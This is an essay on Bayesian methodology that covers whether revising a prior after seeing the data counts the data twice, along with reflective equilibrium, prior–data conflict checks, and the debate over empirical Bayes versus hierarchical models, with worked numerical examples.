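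The prior for aliens is 50% in both models, so the models differ in their likelihoods. In the finer model, grainy evidence has a probability of 9/50 if there are no aliens and 1/50 if there are, whereas the coarse model made the two equal. Dynomight acknowledges that one could lower the likelihood for aliens directly, but prefers the split because it shows why the likelihood should be lower.

One of the critic's three main complaints in the comments is that the categories depend on the data, so the result is not a Bayesian update of any prior the reasoner held beforehand. The critic would rather split the data or average over several models.

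Another objection is that the procedure exposes the reasoner to a sure loss. Suppose the coarse model gives grainy evidence a probability of 0.1 whether or not there are aliens. Beforehand, the reasoner would pay 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if there are aliens and is called off, with the price refunded, if the evidence is not grainy. It would also pay 0.04 for a side bet that pays 0.40 if the evidence is grainy. If grainy evidence arrives, the reasoner refines its model and sells the first bet for 0.10. It loses 0.40 on the first bet and gains 0.36 on the side bet, for a net loss of 0.04. If the evidence is not grainy, the first bet is called off and the reasoner loses the 0.04 it paid for the side bet.

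The critic's third complaint is that one could steer the refinement to any answer. A believer in aliens might put 9% on evasive aliens and 1% on hallucinating witnesses, adjust the other two numbers to keep each side at 50%, and conclude that the probability of aliens is 90%.

Dynomight answers that one should use the data only to choose how to divide up the possibilities. The prior probabilities must be what one would have said before seeing any evidence. A person has a detailed prior in mind but could never write all of it down, so it makes sense to spend the effort on the parts that turn out to matter. If the data show that the conclusion depends on the prior probability of one narrow range of possibilities, one should think harder about that range. The critic objects that nothing limits how far the resulting numbers may be from those of a proper Bayesian analysis.

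Dynomight is right that 50% was the wrong answer by dynomight's own standards. The finer prior is coherent. Someone who held it in advance would expect to reach a credence of about 100% with probability 0.49, 10% with probability 0.10, and 0% with probability 0.41, and these average to 50%, as the Reflection principle requires. If dynomight would have given the same four numbers before seeing the data, the data are counted only once, and the equal likelihoods in the coarse model were a mistake.

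The sure-loss objection counts against a habit of refining in this way, because a bookmaker could predict the revisions. But the objection doesn't show that the reasoner should stay at 50% once it has noticed the mistake.

The critic's complaint about steering is the most serious. The posterior depends entirely on the ratio between the 9% and the 1%, and the 50% prior for aliens does not constrain that ratio. The believer's version is as coherent as dynomight's and satisfies Reflection just as well. One can choose between the two only by honestly answering what one would have said beforehand, and dynomight answered after seeing the footage. The critic doubts that dynomight needed the footage to think of unreliable witnesses, since David Hume was writing about them in the eighteenth century. If the critic is right, dynomight could have set the 9% before seeing the footage, and perhaps the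 1% too.

An artificial reasoner may be able to check this in a way that a person can't. If its designers saved a copy of it from before it saw the data, they can describe the four categories to the copy and ask for its probabilities. The choice of categories would still hint at what the data were like, but the probabilities would come from a reasoner that had not seen the data.

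## Reflective equilibrium: correcting a prior by its consequences

Even when its list of hypotheses is complete, a reasoner may reach a posterior it finds hard to accept. It can accept the posterior anyway, or take it as a sign that it misstated its prior. The second response uses a method that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in 1955 and John Rawls later named *reflective equilibrium*. Goodman held that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. We continue until the rules and inferences agree. Goodman thought this circularity was harmless because we can use each to correct the other.

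Here the prior corresponds to the rule, and the resulting posteriors correspond to the inferences. Suppose an engineer gives the pump program a prior of 0.5 for a fault, and each independent warning light multiplies the odds by four. The engineer also judges that two lights would make a fault as likely as not. These judgments conflict, because two lights raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.94. For two lights to make a fault as likely as not, the prior must be about 0.06. Treating the lights as weaker evidence would not resolve the conflict, since any evidence of a fault raises the probability above a prior of 0.5. The engineer has to give up either the prior or the judgment about two lights, and coherence doesn't determine which.

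The statistician Christian Hennig, commenting on Mayo's post, asks how data could show that a prior was bad. If a prior expresses what someone believed before seeing the data, later events seem irrelevant to whether it expressed that belief correctly. The best answer is that the data only draw attention to a consequence of the prior that nobody had examined, so the engineer could have rejected 0.94 before any light came on.

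### Imagining the results first

The statistician I. J. Good recommended looking for such conflicts before the experiment. In his *device of imaginary results*, a reasoner imagines some data, asks what it would believe after seeing them, and works backwards to the prior. *I need help*, a forum post on the version in E. T. Jaynes's textbook, mentions a Mr Smith who may be telepathic. Suppose Smith guesses coin tosses, and a real telepath would always be right. Each correct guess then doubles the odds that he is telepathic. Someone who would need twenty correct guesses in a row to give telepathy even odds therefore has a prior of about one in a million.

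Good applied the device to extrasensory perception in a discussion recorded in Savage and colleagues (1962), *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He thought a roughly even prior over success rates might satisfy someone expecting about a thousand trials, but not someone who imagined an enormous experiment. If a subject guesses 563 of 1,000 coin tosses correctly, the result favours a real ability over pure guessing by about 110 to 1, given a prior spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A success rate of 50.006% in a billion tosses would be about equally hard to get by luck, but under the same prior it would count against the ability by about 8 to 1, because nearly all of the prior probability is on much larger effects.

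Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs what Good called a "very curious sharply peaked" prior. One such prior spreads half its probability over the full range and the other half between 49.9% and 50.1%. With this prior, the two results favour the ability by about 57 to 1 and 30 to 1.

Another participant, C. B. Winsten, objected that this procedure is not really an application of Bayes' theorem. He argued that the numbers it produces are weights that summarize how a person reacts to evidence, and that they serve as prior probabilities only if another experiment follows. Savage replied that a reasoner who insists on consistency may work from the prior to the posterior or from the posterior to the prior, and that neither direction is better.

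Good wanted a prior that the reasoner would still accept whatever the data turned out to be, but he admitted that finding one might be very difficult. Twenty warning lights can produce over a million patterns, and nobody will think about them all. He distinguished *type I rationality*, which maximizes expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, from *type II rationality*, which takes that time and effort into account. A type II reasoner stops examining its prior when further thought isn't worth the effort, so it will sometimes get a result whose implications it never checked. In a 1971 comment that Mayo quotes, Good accepted that one may change a prior in the light of actual results, so long as one uses type II rationality. Hill (1988), in *A Theory of Bayesian Data Analysis*, likewise calls data analysis largely a "post-data procedure", because time limits how much anyone can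 think through beforehand. This justification is weaker for a program that can quickly simulate thousands of data sets.

### A prior that looks harmless

Suppose the engineer wants a prior for the success rate of a new repair. Statisticians often put such priors on the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds of success, where 0 means a rate of 50% and 4.6 means 99%. The engineer has no strong opinion and so chooses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. This prior has extreme consequences for the success rate, even though it looks vague. The table compares it with a prior whose standard deviation is 1.5.

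| Probability before any data | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate below 1% or above 99% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Success rate between 10% and 90% | 17% | 86% |
| Twenty repairs all succeed or all fail | 73% | 6% |
| Exactly ten of twenty repairs succeed | 0.8% | 5% |

The wider prior gives a probability of about 17% to success rates that are either below one in a million or above 999,999 in a million. Few engineers would believe that about a repair, so most would reject the prior on seeing these figures. Changing it then can't count any data twice, because there are no data yet.

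Now suppose that the engineer skips this step, and all twenty repairs succeed. The wider prior leads to a credence of 87% that the success rate is above 99%, the narrower one leads to 3%, and a prior spread evenly over success rates leads to 19%. The statistician Dennis Lindley would have let the engineer revise the prior after seeing these results. If a prior leads to an unacceptable posterior, he wrote in 1971, he would "modify it to cohere with properties that seem desirable in the inference". Mayo contrasts this with his later remark that he did not know what it would mean for a prior to be "right", since Bayesian theory is about coherence. The two statements are compatible if "unacceptable" means conflicting with the reasoner's other judgments. But then the method can only make a reasoner's opinions agree with each other, which it could do even if those opinions were wrong.

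### Testing the prior against the data

The statistician George Box proposed a more formal check in 1980. A prior and a likelihood together give a probability to every possible data set, found by averaging the likelihood over the prior:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here y is the data and θ the unknown quantity. Box's *prior predictive check* uses this calculation to find the probability of getting data at least as improbable as the data observed. If that probability is very small, something in the prior or the likelihood is probably wrong.

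The repair example shows that this check and Lindley's test can disagree. Suppose ten of the twenty repairs succeed. With the wider prior, that is the least probable count, so the check gives 0.008, a clear warning. Yet the posterior is sensible, centred at 50% and almost the same width as the narrower prior would have produced. If all twenty succeed, the posterior is absurd, but the check gives 1, the best possible result, because no outcome was more probable. A prior can predict the data well and still lead to a conclusion that its owner rejects, so passing Box's check doesn't make a prior acceptable.

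Box's check also doesn't distinguish a bad prior from a bad likelihood. Mayo asks Gelman how one knows which part of a model is at fault. In 2006 Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov gave a partial answer with a test for *prior–data conflict*, which occurs when the data point to values of the unknown quantity that the prior made very improbable. They first test the likelihood using features of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on that quantity. If the likelihood passes, they take a summary of the data that contains all the information about the quantity and ask how surprising it is under the prior.

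Suppose an instrument takes four readings of a quantity, each with a standard error of 1, and the prior for the quantity has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The scatter of the readings around their average tests the likelihood, and the average tests the prior.

| Readings | Box's check on all the data | Scatter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 10, 11 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.57 | 1 in 800,000 |
| −12, −4, 5, 11 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1 |

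Box's check rejects both sets. The separate tests show that in the first set the problem is the prior, and in the second the instrument is much less accurate than the engineer assumed. The distinction matters because in the first set the prior pulls the estimate from 10 down to 9.4, a shift larger than the standard error of the average. A prior with a standard deviation of 10 would leave the estimate at almost exactly 10.

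But the test shows only that the prior and the data disagree, not that the engineer should choose 10 or any other value. An honest prior can also fail the test because something improbable happened, and a wide enough prior will almost never conflict with an average like this one. Anyone who used the test mechanically would therefore tend to choose vague priors, which can also do harm, as the repair example showed.

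### Checking from outside

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, hold that checking a model is not a Bayesian inference. They describe a "Bayesian agent", now often a piece of software, which has a prior over a fixed set of possibilities and learns only by conditioning. The agent is certain that one of these possibilities is exactly true, but the scientist using it is not, and so has to check its work. If every possibility in the set is false, more data usually push the agent towards those closest to the truth by a measure based on likelihood, which may still be badly wrong about the quantity the scientist wants to know.

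Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. They began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that the assumption about income was wrong, so they let its effect vary by state. They then found a much larger gap in voting between rich and poor people in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, and they expanded it again.

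Assuming the same effect in every state gives differences between states a prior probability of zero. Conditioning on more surveys could never have revealed those differences, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. An artificial reasoner that could only condition would therefore have been unable to abandon the first model. To do so, it would need another component, or a person, to compare the model with the data and judge whether it fit well enough.

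On this view, a prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. Gelman and Shalizi point out that most statisticians think their models are false, so their real degree of belief in the whole set of possibilities is 0, not 1. Gelman and Shalizi instead treat the prior as a testable assumption that stabilizes estimates by making them less sensitive to details of the data. Replacing it is then no more incoherent than replacing any other assumption. But as Hennig notes, the posterior can then no longer be interpreted as a rational degree of belief either. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

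### Senn, Cox and Mayo

Senn (2012), in *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong*, argues that a strict subjective Bayesian may never start over after seeing the data. He reasons that if you would change a prior after some result, it was wrong for every result, and concludes that strict Bayesians may not check their models at all. He says that those who try to escape this conclusion always appeal to some deeper level of reasoning, so that "the informal has to come to the rescue of the formal".

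Gelman replies in the comments on Mayo's post that when an inference makes no sense, the analyst has information that the model left out, and should add it and start again. But in Gelman (2012), *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics my reactions to Senn*, he agrees with Senn that the strict subjective approach is impossible, and remarks that anyone who could write down a prior they really believed could also look at the data and write down the posterior.

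Senn is right that a bad prior is bad for every result. An engineer who gives up the wider prior after twenty successes should admit that it would have been just as wrong after ten, although nobody would have noticed. But that is a reason to replace the prior. Senn himself considers informal inference inescapable. He objects to the claim that Bayesian updating is a perfect and complete system of reasoning, and reflective equilibrium doesn't need that claim.

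A harder objection to answer is David Cox's warning that changing a prior after the fact can make very surprising effects seem plausible. Suppose a researcher gives a surprising effect a prior of 0.01, then gets a result ten times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not. The posterior is 0.09. If the researcher then decides that the prior should have been 0.2, the posterior becomes 0.71.

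Hennig suggests judging the whole procedure, including the rule for changing the prior, by how often it leads to error. Suppose the researcher studies 1,000 such effects, of which 10 are real, and the test detects half of the real ones and gives a false alarm for 5% of the rest. The test will produce about 5 true positives and 50 false ones. If the researcher raises the prior to 0.2 after each positive result, the analysis will give each effect that tested positive a 71% probability of being real. Only about 9% of them are real, which matches the probability given by the original prior. Hennig had not seen anyone analyse such a procedure, and without that analysis it is hard to know how much to trust the revised posteriors.

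Mayo generalizes the objection by asking what stops anyone from arranging the posterior they want. A commenter replies that one could ask the same about deduction, since people revise their premises when they dislike a conclusion, and nobody takes this as a reason to abandon logic. Mayo answers that circular arguments are also valid, but worthless because they give no reason to believe the conclusion. The same is true of a posterior whose prior someone chose in order to produce it. The analogy with deduction does show that revising a prior is compatible with Bayesian updating, but Mayo is right that this doesn't make the result credible. To make it credible, the reasoner needs grounds for the new prior other than the posterior it leads to.

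### The data that did not occur

One safeguard is to require that the revised prior also give acceptable posteriors for data sets that did not occur. The statistician Philip Dawid describes something similar in the comments on Mayo's post. His ideal reasoner considers what it would be reasonable to believe after various extreme results, and adjusts those hypothetical posteriors until a single prior could have produced them all. He stresses that this exercise is purely mental and uses no actual data.

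The safeguard works well in simple cases. If the engineer raises the pump program's prior from 0.5 to 0.7 after seeing the light, the credence in a fault rises from 0.8 to 0.9. But if the light had stayed off, the new prior would have led to a credence of 0.37, compared with 0.2 under the old one. An engineer who thinks 0.37 is too high for a pump with no warning light can't consistently adopt 0.7.

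Mayo points out that people can make claims about unseen data without being held to them. Suppose someone who strongly believes a hypothesis sees a result that counts against it. They lower their credence slightly and say that a much worse result would have changed their mind. This is false, but nobody will find out because the worse result didn't occur. A prior built from such answers can look open-minded and still protect the hypothesis from the data they have. This weakness doesn't affect Dawid's exercise if the reasoner completes it before seeing the data, but it is a serious problem if they do it afterwards.

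Hiding which data set is real would make it harder to give convenient answers. The engineer could simulate several data sets, mix the real one in, and ask a colleague who has not seen the results to judge the posterior for each. The colleague could still be biased towards a hypothesis, but couldn't apply a more lenient standard to the real data set than to the simulated ones.

The safeguard also fails when a change to the prior affects the conclusions only for the data that occurred. In the earlier coin example, a reasoner sees ten tosses and then gives a prior of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce that sequence. The hypothesis then has a posterior of 0.91. Any of the other 1,023 sequences would have refuted it, and the reasoner would have gone back to believing in a fair coin. The revised prior is therefore acceptable on every data set that did not occur, but the revision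 is plainly illegitimate.

To catch this, the reasoner has to apply the test to the rule behind the revision as well as to the revised prior. Whatever justified giving 0.01 to a hypothesis tailored to this sequence would also justify giving 0.01 to one tailored to any other sequence. There are 1,024 such hypotheses, so their priors would add up to more than 10. If they share a total of 0.01 instead, the one that fits the observed tosses gets a posterior of only 0.01, which is too low to count as a discovery.

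## Empirical Bayes: estimating the prior from the data

An engineer with only one pump has little to check a prior against except other judgments. If she has a hundred similar pumps and gives each a prior of 0.5 for a fault, she should expect about fifty to be faulty, and the pumps' warning lights are evidence about the actual number. In *empirical Bayes*, statisticians use this kind of evidence to estimate the prior. They then update the estimated prior on each pump's data, including data they already used in the estimate.

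The harm this does depends largely on the number of pumps. In the earlier example of a factory whose fault rate is either 0.3 or 0.7, adopting 0.7 after seeing one light on gave a credence of 0.90 in a fault, while weighing up both rates gave 0.80. If the program sees ten pumps with six lights on, weighing up both rates gives 0.83 for a pump whose light is on. With 100 pumps and 62 lights on, the data are over 100,000 times as probable under the higher rate, so weighing up both rates gives 0.90, the same as the short cut.

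### From Robbins to baseball

The statistician Herbert Robbins introduced empirical Bayes in the 1950s for problems with many similar unknowns, each measured once. As Petrone, Rizzelli and colleagues (2014) describe the setting in *Empirical Bayes methods in classical and Bayesian inference*, the unknowns all come from a common distribution G, and each produces a noisy observation. If we knew G, we could use it as the prior for every unknown. We don't, but we can learn something about it from the observations taken together.

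Robbins found that for some kinds of data one can get the posterior mean without working out G at all. Suppose that each of 1,000 pumps breaks down at random at its own steady rate. For a pump with x breakdowns last year, the estimated rate is

(x + 1) × (number of pumps with x + 1 breakdowns) / (number of pumps with x breakdowns)

If 600 pumps had no breakdowns, 240 had one and 100 had two, the estimate is 240/600 = 0.4 a year for a pump with none and 2 × 100/240 = 0.83 for a pump with one. Nobody has to state a prior, but the formula goes wrong where data are scarce. If three pumps broke down five times and none broke down six times, it gives those three an estimated rate of zero, which no prior could produce. Polson and colleagues make a similar complaint about modern methods that smooth the distribution of the observations without estimating a prior, because the resulting "posterior mean"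 may not be the posterior mean under any model. Methods that estimate G itself don't have this problem.

Charles Stein and Willard James arrived at a related method without assuming any prior. They considered p unknowns, each measured with the same known error variance σ², and replaced each measurement xᵢ with

[1 − (p − 2)σ² / (x₁² + … + x_p²)] × xᵢ

The James–Stein estimator usually pulls the measurements towards zero. James and Stein proved that with three or more unknowns, measured with independent normal errors of equal, known variance, it has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. Empirical Bayes offers an explanation. If the unknowns come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the best estimate shrinks each measurement by an amount that depends on the spread of that distribution, and the James–Stein formula uses the sum of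 the squared measurements to estimate that spread.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris, who developed this interpretation in the 1970s, tried it on 18 major-league baseball players. They used each player's batting average over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. Their version shrinks each player's average towards the group average of 0.265 instead of towards zero.

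| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| Frank Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| Thurman Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| Max Alvis | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.200 |
| Total squared error, all 18 players | 0.077 | 0.022 | |

The James–Stein estimate was more accurate than the early average for 16 of the 18 players. Luck alone would make averages over 45 at-bats vary almost as much as these did, so the method keeps only 21% of each player's distance from the group average. Most of the improvement comes from using the group average at all, since predicting that average, 0.265, for every player would have given a total error of about 0.024.

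### Averaging and plugging in

Let θᵢ be one of the unknowns, xᵢ its measurement and x all the measurements together. Let η be the hyperparameter, such as the factory's fault rate or the spread of the players' abilities. A *hierarchical model* also has a prior for η, called a *hyperprior*. The two methods then differ in one step:

- Hierarchical: p(θᵢ | x) = ∫ p(θᵢ | xᵢ, η) p(η | x) dη
- Empirical Bayes: p(θᵢ | x) ≈ p(θᵢ | xᵢ, η̂)

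The hierarchical posterior averages over all values of η, weighting each by its probability given the data, whereas the empirical Bayes posterior treats a single estimate, η̂, as certain. This estimate is usually the value of η that makes all the data most probable after averaging over the unknowns. I. J. Good called this method *type II maximum likelihood* because it applies maximum likelihood to the hyperparameter, not to the unknowns.

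The weakness of plugging in is clearest with a single unknown, θ. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and unknown variance A, and we measure it once, with error variance 1, and get 3. The prior and the error together give the measurement a variance of A + 1. A measurement of 3 is most probable when A + 1 = 3², so the estimate of A is 8. The posterior mean is then 3 × 8/9 = 2.67, and the posterior variance is 8/9 = 0.89.

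These figures don't account for how poorly we know A. The measurement is nearly two thirds as probable under A = 2 or A = 50 as under A = 8, and those two values would give posterior means of 2.00 and 2.94. If we use a hyperprior that makes the shrinkage fraction, 1/(A + 1), uniform between 0 and 1, the hierarchical posterior has a mean of 2.08 and a standard deviation of 1.07, compared with 2.67 and 0.94 from plugging in A = 8.

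The problem is worse with a smaller measurement. If the measurement had been 0.5, the best-fitting value of A would be zero, and the empirical Bayes posterior would put all its probability on θ = 0. The reasoner would be certain of θ's exact value after a single measurement whose error was twice the size of the reading.

Each additional unknown provides evidence about A. If the average squared measurement is still 9, the estimate of A is still 8 but becomes more precise.

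| Number of unknowns | Rough standard error of A | Posterior mean for a measurement of 3, with A one standard error lower or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.40 to 2.77 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.61 to 2.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.65 to 2.68 |

Plugging in 8 instead of averaging over A hardly matters with a thousand unknowns, but with only a few, plugging in an estimate makes the intervals too narrow. Suppose there are five unknowns, and A and the error variance are both 1. The estimate of A is then zero about 22% of the time. When it is, the supposed 95% intervals shrink to single points and miss every unknown, so overall they contain the true value at most about 78% of the time. The estimate is zero about 3% of the time with 20 unknowns and almost never with 100.

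Polson and colleagues cite Morris (1983), Laird and Louis (1987), and Carlin and Gelfand (1990), who all found that empirical Bayes intervals contain the true value less often than they should, by an amount that depends on how precisely the data determine the hyperparameter. Laird and Louis proposed corrections that widen the intervals, including one that simulates new data sets and re-estimates the hyperparameter each time. Polson and colleagues see such corrections as a way to restore the uncertainty that empirical Bayes discarded, and as an implicit admission that the hierarchical answer was correct.

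### Lindley's charge and Good's defence

According to Polson and colleagues, Dennis Lindley used to say that the only thing worse than a frequentist, a statistician who does without priors, was an empirical Bayesian. He objected that such a statistician looks at the data, picks a prior to suit them, and then computes a posterior as though the prior had come first. The method therefore fails the earlier test for double counting, which requires a joint probability model specified without the data.

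A related objection is that the conclusion depends on how one estimates the hyperparameter, even when the data and the likelihood are the same, whereas a reasoner with a hyperprior would have only one answer. In the baseball data, the James–Stein formula keeps 21% of each player's distance from the group average, but type II maximum likelihood keeps only about 5%. Clemente's estimate is 0.294 by the first method and 0.273 by the second.

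The charge of using the data twice needs more care, because xᵢ also appears twice in the hierarchical formula, once in the posterior for η and once in the posterior for θᵢ. That isn't double counting. Written out in full, the second factor is

p(θᵢ | xᵢ, η) = p(xᵢ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ | η) / p(xᵢ | η)

The divisor p(xᵢ | η) cancels xᵢ's contribution to the posterior for η, so the likelihood of xᵢ enters only once. Plugging in η̂ loses this cancellation and counts xᵢ twice, but with many unknowns a single measurement has little influence on η̂. Treating η̂ as the known value of η is usually the bigger fault.

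As a precaution, one could estimate each player's prior from the other players only. For Clemente, this would lower his estimated average from 0.294 to about 0.27, further from the 0.346 he went on to hit. His early average was one of the main signs that the players differed in ability, and a hierarchical model would rightly use it.

Good defended empirical Bayes as an approximation. If the hyperprior is fairly flat, the value of η that makes the data most probable is close to the most probable value of η given the data. If the data also determine η precisely, plugging in that value gives nearly the same answer as averaging over η. The method is therefore reliable only when there are many unknowns. This view seems right because it explains both the method's successes and its narrow intervals.

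Polson and colleagues' favourite success is William DuMouchel's system for finding dangerous side effects of drugs. A regulator's database records how many reports there are for each pairing of a drug with an adverse event, and many counts are tiny. DuMouchel compared each count with the number expected by chance, fitted a prior to the ratios across thousands of pairings, and used that prior to shrink the unreliable ratios. Regulators have used the system for two decades. A full hierarchical model gives nearly identical answers in this case because so many pairings leave little doubt about the hyperparameters.

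In a 1981 paper with John Deely, Lindley proposed a remedy called *Bayes empirical Bayes*, which gives the hyperparameter a proper hyperprior and computes the full posterior. The data on other players still inform the estimate for Clemente, but the result now also reflects the uncertainty about the spread of abilities. However, someone has to choose the hyperprior, which is what many people hoped to avoid by estimating the prior.

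### When the two methods merge

In *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012) set out to prove statisticians' common assumption that the choice between the methods won't matter with enough data, and found exceptions. They studied repeated measurements of a single unknown, so their results don't cover Robbins's setting, where the number of unknowns grows.

They distinguish two kinds of agreement. In *weak merging*, the two posteriors eventually give nearly the same average for any bounded quantity that varies continuously with the unknown. Every Bayesian can be sure of this if and only if the empirical Bayes posterior converges to the truth, whatever the truth is. *Strong merging* requires the posteriors to give nearly the same probability to every event. Under certain conditions, it holds if no prior in the family gives the true value an unlimited probability density.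 The type II maximum likelihood estimate then approaches what they call the oracle value, which selects the prior with the highest density at the truth.

Strong merging can fail if the family includes priors that concentrate arbitrarily tightly on the true value. In the example with unknown variance A, suppose θ is 0, the value on which the prior is centred. The estimate of A is then zero about 68% of the time, however many measurements we take. In those cases the empirical Bayes reasoner becomes certain that θ = 0, while a hierarchical reasoner keeps a narrow spread of probability around 0. If θ is not 0, the chance of this false precision disappears as measurements accumulate.

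Estimating the centre of the prior as well as its variance is worse. The best-fitting prior then has no spread and is centred on the average of the measurements, so the posterior assigns all its probability to that average. Petrone and colleagues advise against combining such families of priors with type II maximum likelihood. They give a similar explanation for a result of Scott and Berger on choosing which variables to include in a regression. If the analyst estimates the proportion of variables that matter, the estimate can be exactly 0 or 1, and the prior then assigns all its probability to none of them mattering or all its probability to every one of them mattering.

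### The 2025–2026 dispute

Wu, Weinstein and Blei (2025) defend the method on different grounds in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes*. They start with Bruno de Finetti's theorem about *exchangeable* quantities, whose joint probability stays the same if we shuffle them. If we could extend a set of exchangeable unknowns indefinitely, a Bayesian must treat them as independent draws from some distribution G, with a probability distribution over what G is. They thus derive the hierarchical model from a judgment of symmetry. Empirical Bayes keeps the model but replaces the distribution over G with a single estimate.

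Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to other symmetries. In a table of gene activity, for example, it may be reasonable to shuffle the patients or the genes but not the individual entries. A more general theorem gives the form the prior must take, and they estimate the rest by type II maximum likelihood, often with a neural network. In simulations of noisy tables, their method had the lowest error of three empirical Bayes methods in 50 of 60 settings.

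They offer two reasons for using a single estimate. It is easier to compute, and all the data come from one draw of G, so the ideal posterior over G should concentrate around that draw as the data grow. They leave most of the theory open, including how much data the method needs.

Polson and colleagues published their critique in May 2026, before a lecture on the subject by David Blei. They object to the name because Deely and Lindley used a hyperprior and Wu and colleagues do not. They also argue that the symmetry theorems establish the form of a prior but provide no way to learn it from a finite sample. In their view, the old problem remains, except that one must now estimate a whole function instead of a number, and the function's uncertainty is harder to propagate. They would put a prior on the function, as Blei did in earlier work with McAuliffe and Jordan.

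Wu and colleagues' simulations give this objection some support. In one set, the method also uses background information about each row and column. In the simplest simulation of this set, its error on a 20-by-20 table was 35% of the error in the raw data, compared with 11% for a reasoner given the true prior. On a 100-by-100 table, the figures were 10% and 9%. Not knowing the prior added a lot of error in the small table and little in the large one, as Good's account would predict. These figures measure only the accuracy of the estimates, not whether the intervals are wide enough, which is Polson and colleagues' main concern.

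*A Fresh Look at Empirical Bayes* (Blei, 2026), a preview of the lecture, adds an application that separates the two faults in Lindley's charge. Large observational studies of a treatment can be precise but biased. Researchers can learn how large these biases tend to be from *calibration studies*, which look for an effect already known to be zero, so any effect they find is bias.

Suppose five large calibration studies find effects of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a new study of the same kind finds an effect of 5. Plugging in the best-fitting bias distribution gives a corrected effect of 3, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.8. A hierarchical model with a standard vague hyperprior gives the same estimate, but its interval runs from −1.8 to 7.8. Only the first interval excludes an effect of zero. The prior came from different studies, so no data were counted twice. The first interval is too narrow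 because five studies can't determine the distribution of biases precisely.

The Joint Statistical Meetings (JSM) scheduled the lecture for 4 August 2026. Blei does not appear to have published a reply to the critique, and the main text of Wu and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the critique. Polson and colleagues are right that the paper plugs in an estimate and ignores its uncertainty. They are less convincing when they say that a proper hyperprior adds negligible extra work. They acknowledge that the standard algorithms for their preferred prior can be slow in large problems, and that people still estimate its main hyperparameter because a hyperprior for it is hard to specify.

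### Revising a prior or updating a larger one

In Robbins's setting, empirical Bayes is mostly implicit updating. The distribution G is a fact about the pumps or the players, so a reasoner can be uncertain about it and learn about it like any other fact. Someone with a hyperprior over fault rates who sees 100 pumps reaches a new prior for the 101st by conditionalization alone. A reasoner who plugs in an estimate of G gets nearly the same result, and is approximating that update rather than abandoning a prior.

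The same calculation can also replace the reasoner's prior. Suppose a reasoner was sure that A was 1, which gives a posterior mean of 1.5 after a measurement of 3. If it then adopts A = 8 because that fits the measurement better, and moves to 2.67, it has given up its prior, because it had no broader prior that allowed for A = 8. An empirical Bayesian would use the same formula, so we can tell the two cases apart only by whether the reasoner was uncertain about A beforehand.

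If the reasoner is updating a larger prior, we can ask where that prior came from and whether the data may revise it too. One could put a further prior on the hyperprior, and so on, but averaging over all the levels always yields a single prior for the unknowns, fixed in advance. Extra levels let a reasoner learn more by updating, but they never justify replacing the top level, and any reasoner that can finish its calculations has to stop adding levels at some point.

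A reasoner can stop adding levels with little harm if the top level hardly affects its conclusions. Petrone and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true value was 2, and tried hyperpriors with initial guesses of the prior variance ranging from 1/3 to 10. With 20 measurements, which averaged 1.835, the hierarchical estimates of the true value ranged only from 1.68 to 1.82. With 50 measurements, which averaged 2.009, they ranged from 1.95 to 2.01. Yet the data barely corrected the guesses about the prior variance. A reasoner who started with a guess of 10 still had an estimate of about 9 after 50 measurements, because one unknown gives little information about how much such unknowns vary. A reasoner can check whether the top level matters by trying several hyperpriors, so it doesn't need an endless series of levels.

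Adding levels can't correct a mistaken judgment about which unknowns belong together. Clemente had won four batting titles before 1970, but the baseball model treats the 18 players as interchangeable, so it can't use that fact. It pulled his estimate down to 0.294, and he hit 0.346. Data on more players would have improved the estimate of G without fixing this. Somebody has to replace the model with one that gives Clemente a different prior. His titles are a good reason to do so, and because they come from earlier seasons, using them doesn't count any of the 1970 data twice.

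## Would a self-modifying agent rewrite its own prior?

A statistician can replace a model that wrongly treats Clemente as interchangeable with other players. A program that can edit its own code could make such a change itself, and could also rewrite its prior. This is becoming practical, since Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-improving agents are moving from research into deployed systems.

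There is a simple argument that a rational agent would not rewrite its prior. The agent has to use its current prior to predict whether an edit would be worth making. Coherent credences are immodest under any proper scoring rule, so the agent expects every other prior to be less accurate than its own.

The argument also applies to practical decisions. Suppose that shutting down the pump costs 3, running a faulty pump costs 10, and running a sound one costs nothing. The pump program should then shut the pump down whenever its credence in a fault is above 0.3. With its prior of 0.5, it shuts the pump down if the warning light comes on and runs it if the light stays off, at an expected cost of 2.5. If it rewrote its prior to 0.7, its credence in a fault would be 0.37 even with the light off, so it would always shut the pump down, at a cost of 3. A prior of 0.6 would lead to the same decisions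 as 0.5, so the program would have no reason to prefer either. By the program's own calculation, no other prior has a lower expected cost than its current one.

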